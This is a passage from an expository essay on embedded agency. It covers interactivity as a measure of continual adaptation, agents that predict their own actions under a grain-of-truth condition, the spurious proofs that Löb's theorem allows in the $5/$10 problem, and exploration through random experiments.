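In a comment, a reader raised a difficulty with Wentworth's plan to solve abstraction first for maps that don't affect the world. When a map does affect the world, the agent has to choose the map partly for its effects, or the agent may cause a disaster by predicting one. The reader also doubted that one kind of probability could cover both ordinary ignorance and cases where an agent must randomise because something reacts to its prediction. Wentworth replied that he still expected the answer to look like probability.

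### When the agent keeps changing

The planner's methods stay the same for months, so its old records remain useful. Lewandowski and colleagues study an agent whose behaviour keeps changing, so that any fixed self-model goes out of date. They measure its ability to keep adapting with a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

K(future) is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that does so when given the past inputs and outputs. An agent that does the same thing forever scores low because both terms are small. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because the past doesn't help and both terms are large. A high score requires complicated behaviour that the agent's past largely explains.

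They argue that the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between some fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. A larger agent can therefore reach a higher score, but every agent has a ceiling. The proof of the ceiling has a gap, though, because it treats the whole record as the agent's output, although the record includes inputs from outside. If the environment kept repeating the same random-looking sequence of a thousand digits, even a trivial agent would score highly. The argument is safer when an agent observes only its own outputs, as in their experiments.

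No program can calculate K in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. At each step, a neural network called the policy turned the agent's last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, into its next one. A simple linear predictor forecast the agent's later actions. The researchers ran the policy ten steps ahead and compared two copies of the predictor, one frozen and one that kept learning. They trained the policy to make the frozen copy's errors as large as possible compared with the learning copy's. The policy therefore had to behave in ways that an old self-model would get wrong but an updated one could predict.

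Policies with only linear layers kept producing actions that formed a slowly changing wave, which a linear predictor could follow for a short time but had to keep relearning. Making these networks deeper raised their scores a lot, while making them wider helped only a little. Policies with ReLU units, the standard nonlinear kind, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure.

Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the training method becomes unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten imagined steps made them behave like networks with 40 layers. The scoring rule also gives any agent a score of zero once its predictor stops learning. The experiments therefore compare how well networks cope with constant change, and don't show how often a useful agent would need to relearn its own behaviour.

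### Predicting one's own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al.) describes agents that predict their own actions the same way they predict everything else. AIXI considers many possible environments but leaves itself out of them. These agents instead consider many possible "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's next action and to what it will observe afterwards. The agent starts with a weight for each universe and updates the weights after every action and every observation, so it can learn about the world from which actions it takes as well as from what it observes.

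The main theorem depends on a condition called a grain of truth. Let μ be the true universe, including the agent, and let ρ be the agent's weighted average of all the universes it considers. The condition is that for some fixed number C greater than zero, and for every possible history h,

ρ(h) ≥ C × μ(h)

The agent meets the condition if the true universe is on its list with any positive weight. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probability it gives to any future event and the true probability shrinks towards zero. These events include its own actions as well as what it will observe.

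The starting weight also limits the total cost of the agent's mistakes. If the true universe had a weight of one in a thousand, the agent's expected loss over its whole life would be at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. (This loss is the number of extra bits needed to record what happens using the agent's probabilities instead of the true ones.)

The condition is hard to meet because the agent's list affects what the agent does. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might use. If the first player's strategy is missing from the second player's list, adding it would change the second player's beliefs. The second player might then choose a different strategy, which might be missing from the first player's list. Adding that one could change the first player's strategy. To meet the condition, the lists must already contain the strategies that players with those lists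 would choose, which is another kind of fixed point.

Meulemans and colleagues construct such lists in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles, the imaginary machines that randomise to avoid contradictions. The second uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about the average prediction of all programs that can consult it. The new oracle ignores programs that never produce an answer, whereas a reflective oracle may assign them arbitrary outputs. But every agent that uses the new oracle must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

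An agent that predicts its own actions can use those predictions to learn about similar agents. Suppose it plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a program much like itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the other program makes the same choice as the agent. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other program, it expects 2p from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 75%.

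Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because the agent's choice doesn't cause the other program to do anything, and defecting gives a payoff 1 higher whatever the other program does. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent is part of the world and doesn't intervene from outside it, so it shouldn't ignore what its choices reveal. The convergence theorem doesn't settle this dispute, since it concerns only the accuracy of predictions.

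Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices, either. The theorem covers the history that actually happens, and the agent may never find out what its other options would have led to. Suppose it believes that departing from its routine would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe. It will stick to the routine, predict its own behaviour perfectly and never discover its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic routine in any deterministic environment, some set of beliefs makes that routine look best.

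No computer could run these agents, because they must all share the same uncomputable oracle and update perfectly over an infinite list of universes. Meulemans and colleagues say the shared oracle amounts to consistency computed in advance. They expect any practical version, such as a neural network, to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they don't know how gradually the benefits would then disappear.

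Demski and Garrabrant's essay for MIRI describes what can go wrong when the truth is not among the possibilities an agent considers. For example, suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only the possibilities that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Each head favours one possibility and each tail favours the other by the same amount. The agent's confidence will keep shifting between the two forever, and it will be almost certain of each at different times. Even so, its total loss will never exceed that of the best possibility it considers by more than a fixed amount. An agent that considers a good rough model of itself will therefore predict almost as well as that model, even if no exact model would fit inside the agent.

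### Choosing an action already predicted

*Embedded Agency* describes a puzzle that arises even when an agent knows everything about its situation. The agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible, so it should take the $10. But if it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, it has trouble working out what would happen if it took the $5. The usual formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero.

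An agent that reasons logically can still take $5 when it could have taken $10. Suppose an agent searches for a proof that taking the $5 gives it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P has a proof. With enough time, the agent will find the proof and take the $5.
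2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in standard logic a false statement implies anything.
3. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove that about a statement can also prove the statement.

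P therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5 without making a logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof spurious, since the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

One remedy is for the agent to search for proofs of what each choice leads to, shortest first, and act on the first ones it finds. In this simple case it takes the $10. But if the world is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one stays short, so the agent may find the spurious one first. A reader suggested using a weaker logic in which false statements don't imply everything. That would block the second step, but the reader didn't supply a worked-out replacement.

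Another remedy is to keep the agent from ever being completely certain what it will do. Meulemans and colleagues require their agents to give every possible history some probability, which they call a grain of uncertainty. It is enough for the agent to consider one universe where everything happens at random. The agent then never has to divide by zero, but its estimates can still be absurd. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent does many things badly. If that is its only reason for going left, it may never learn that the right path is better.

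The agent can correct such beliefs by occasionally trying something else. The delivery planner could use the quick method on 2% of the mornings when it would normally use the careful one. With 60 parcels, this costs an average of 4p a morning. It gives the planner up-to-date evidence from real use of both methods, so it can compare them even if it already knows which it will choose. For this to work in general, the agent must not be able to predict when it will experiment. If it could, it might treat experiments as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

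Experiments can still mislead an agent when others are predicting it. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is very good at judging character. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, and the agent will find that stealing is profitable. But if it then decided to steal regularly, the interviewer would foresee that and wouldn't hire it. The planner doesn't have this problem, because the time it takes to plan a route doesn't depend on what anyone expects it to do.
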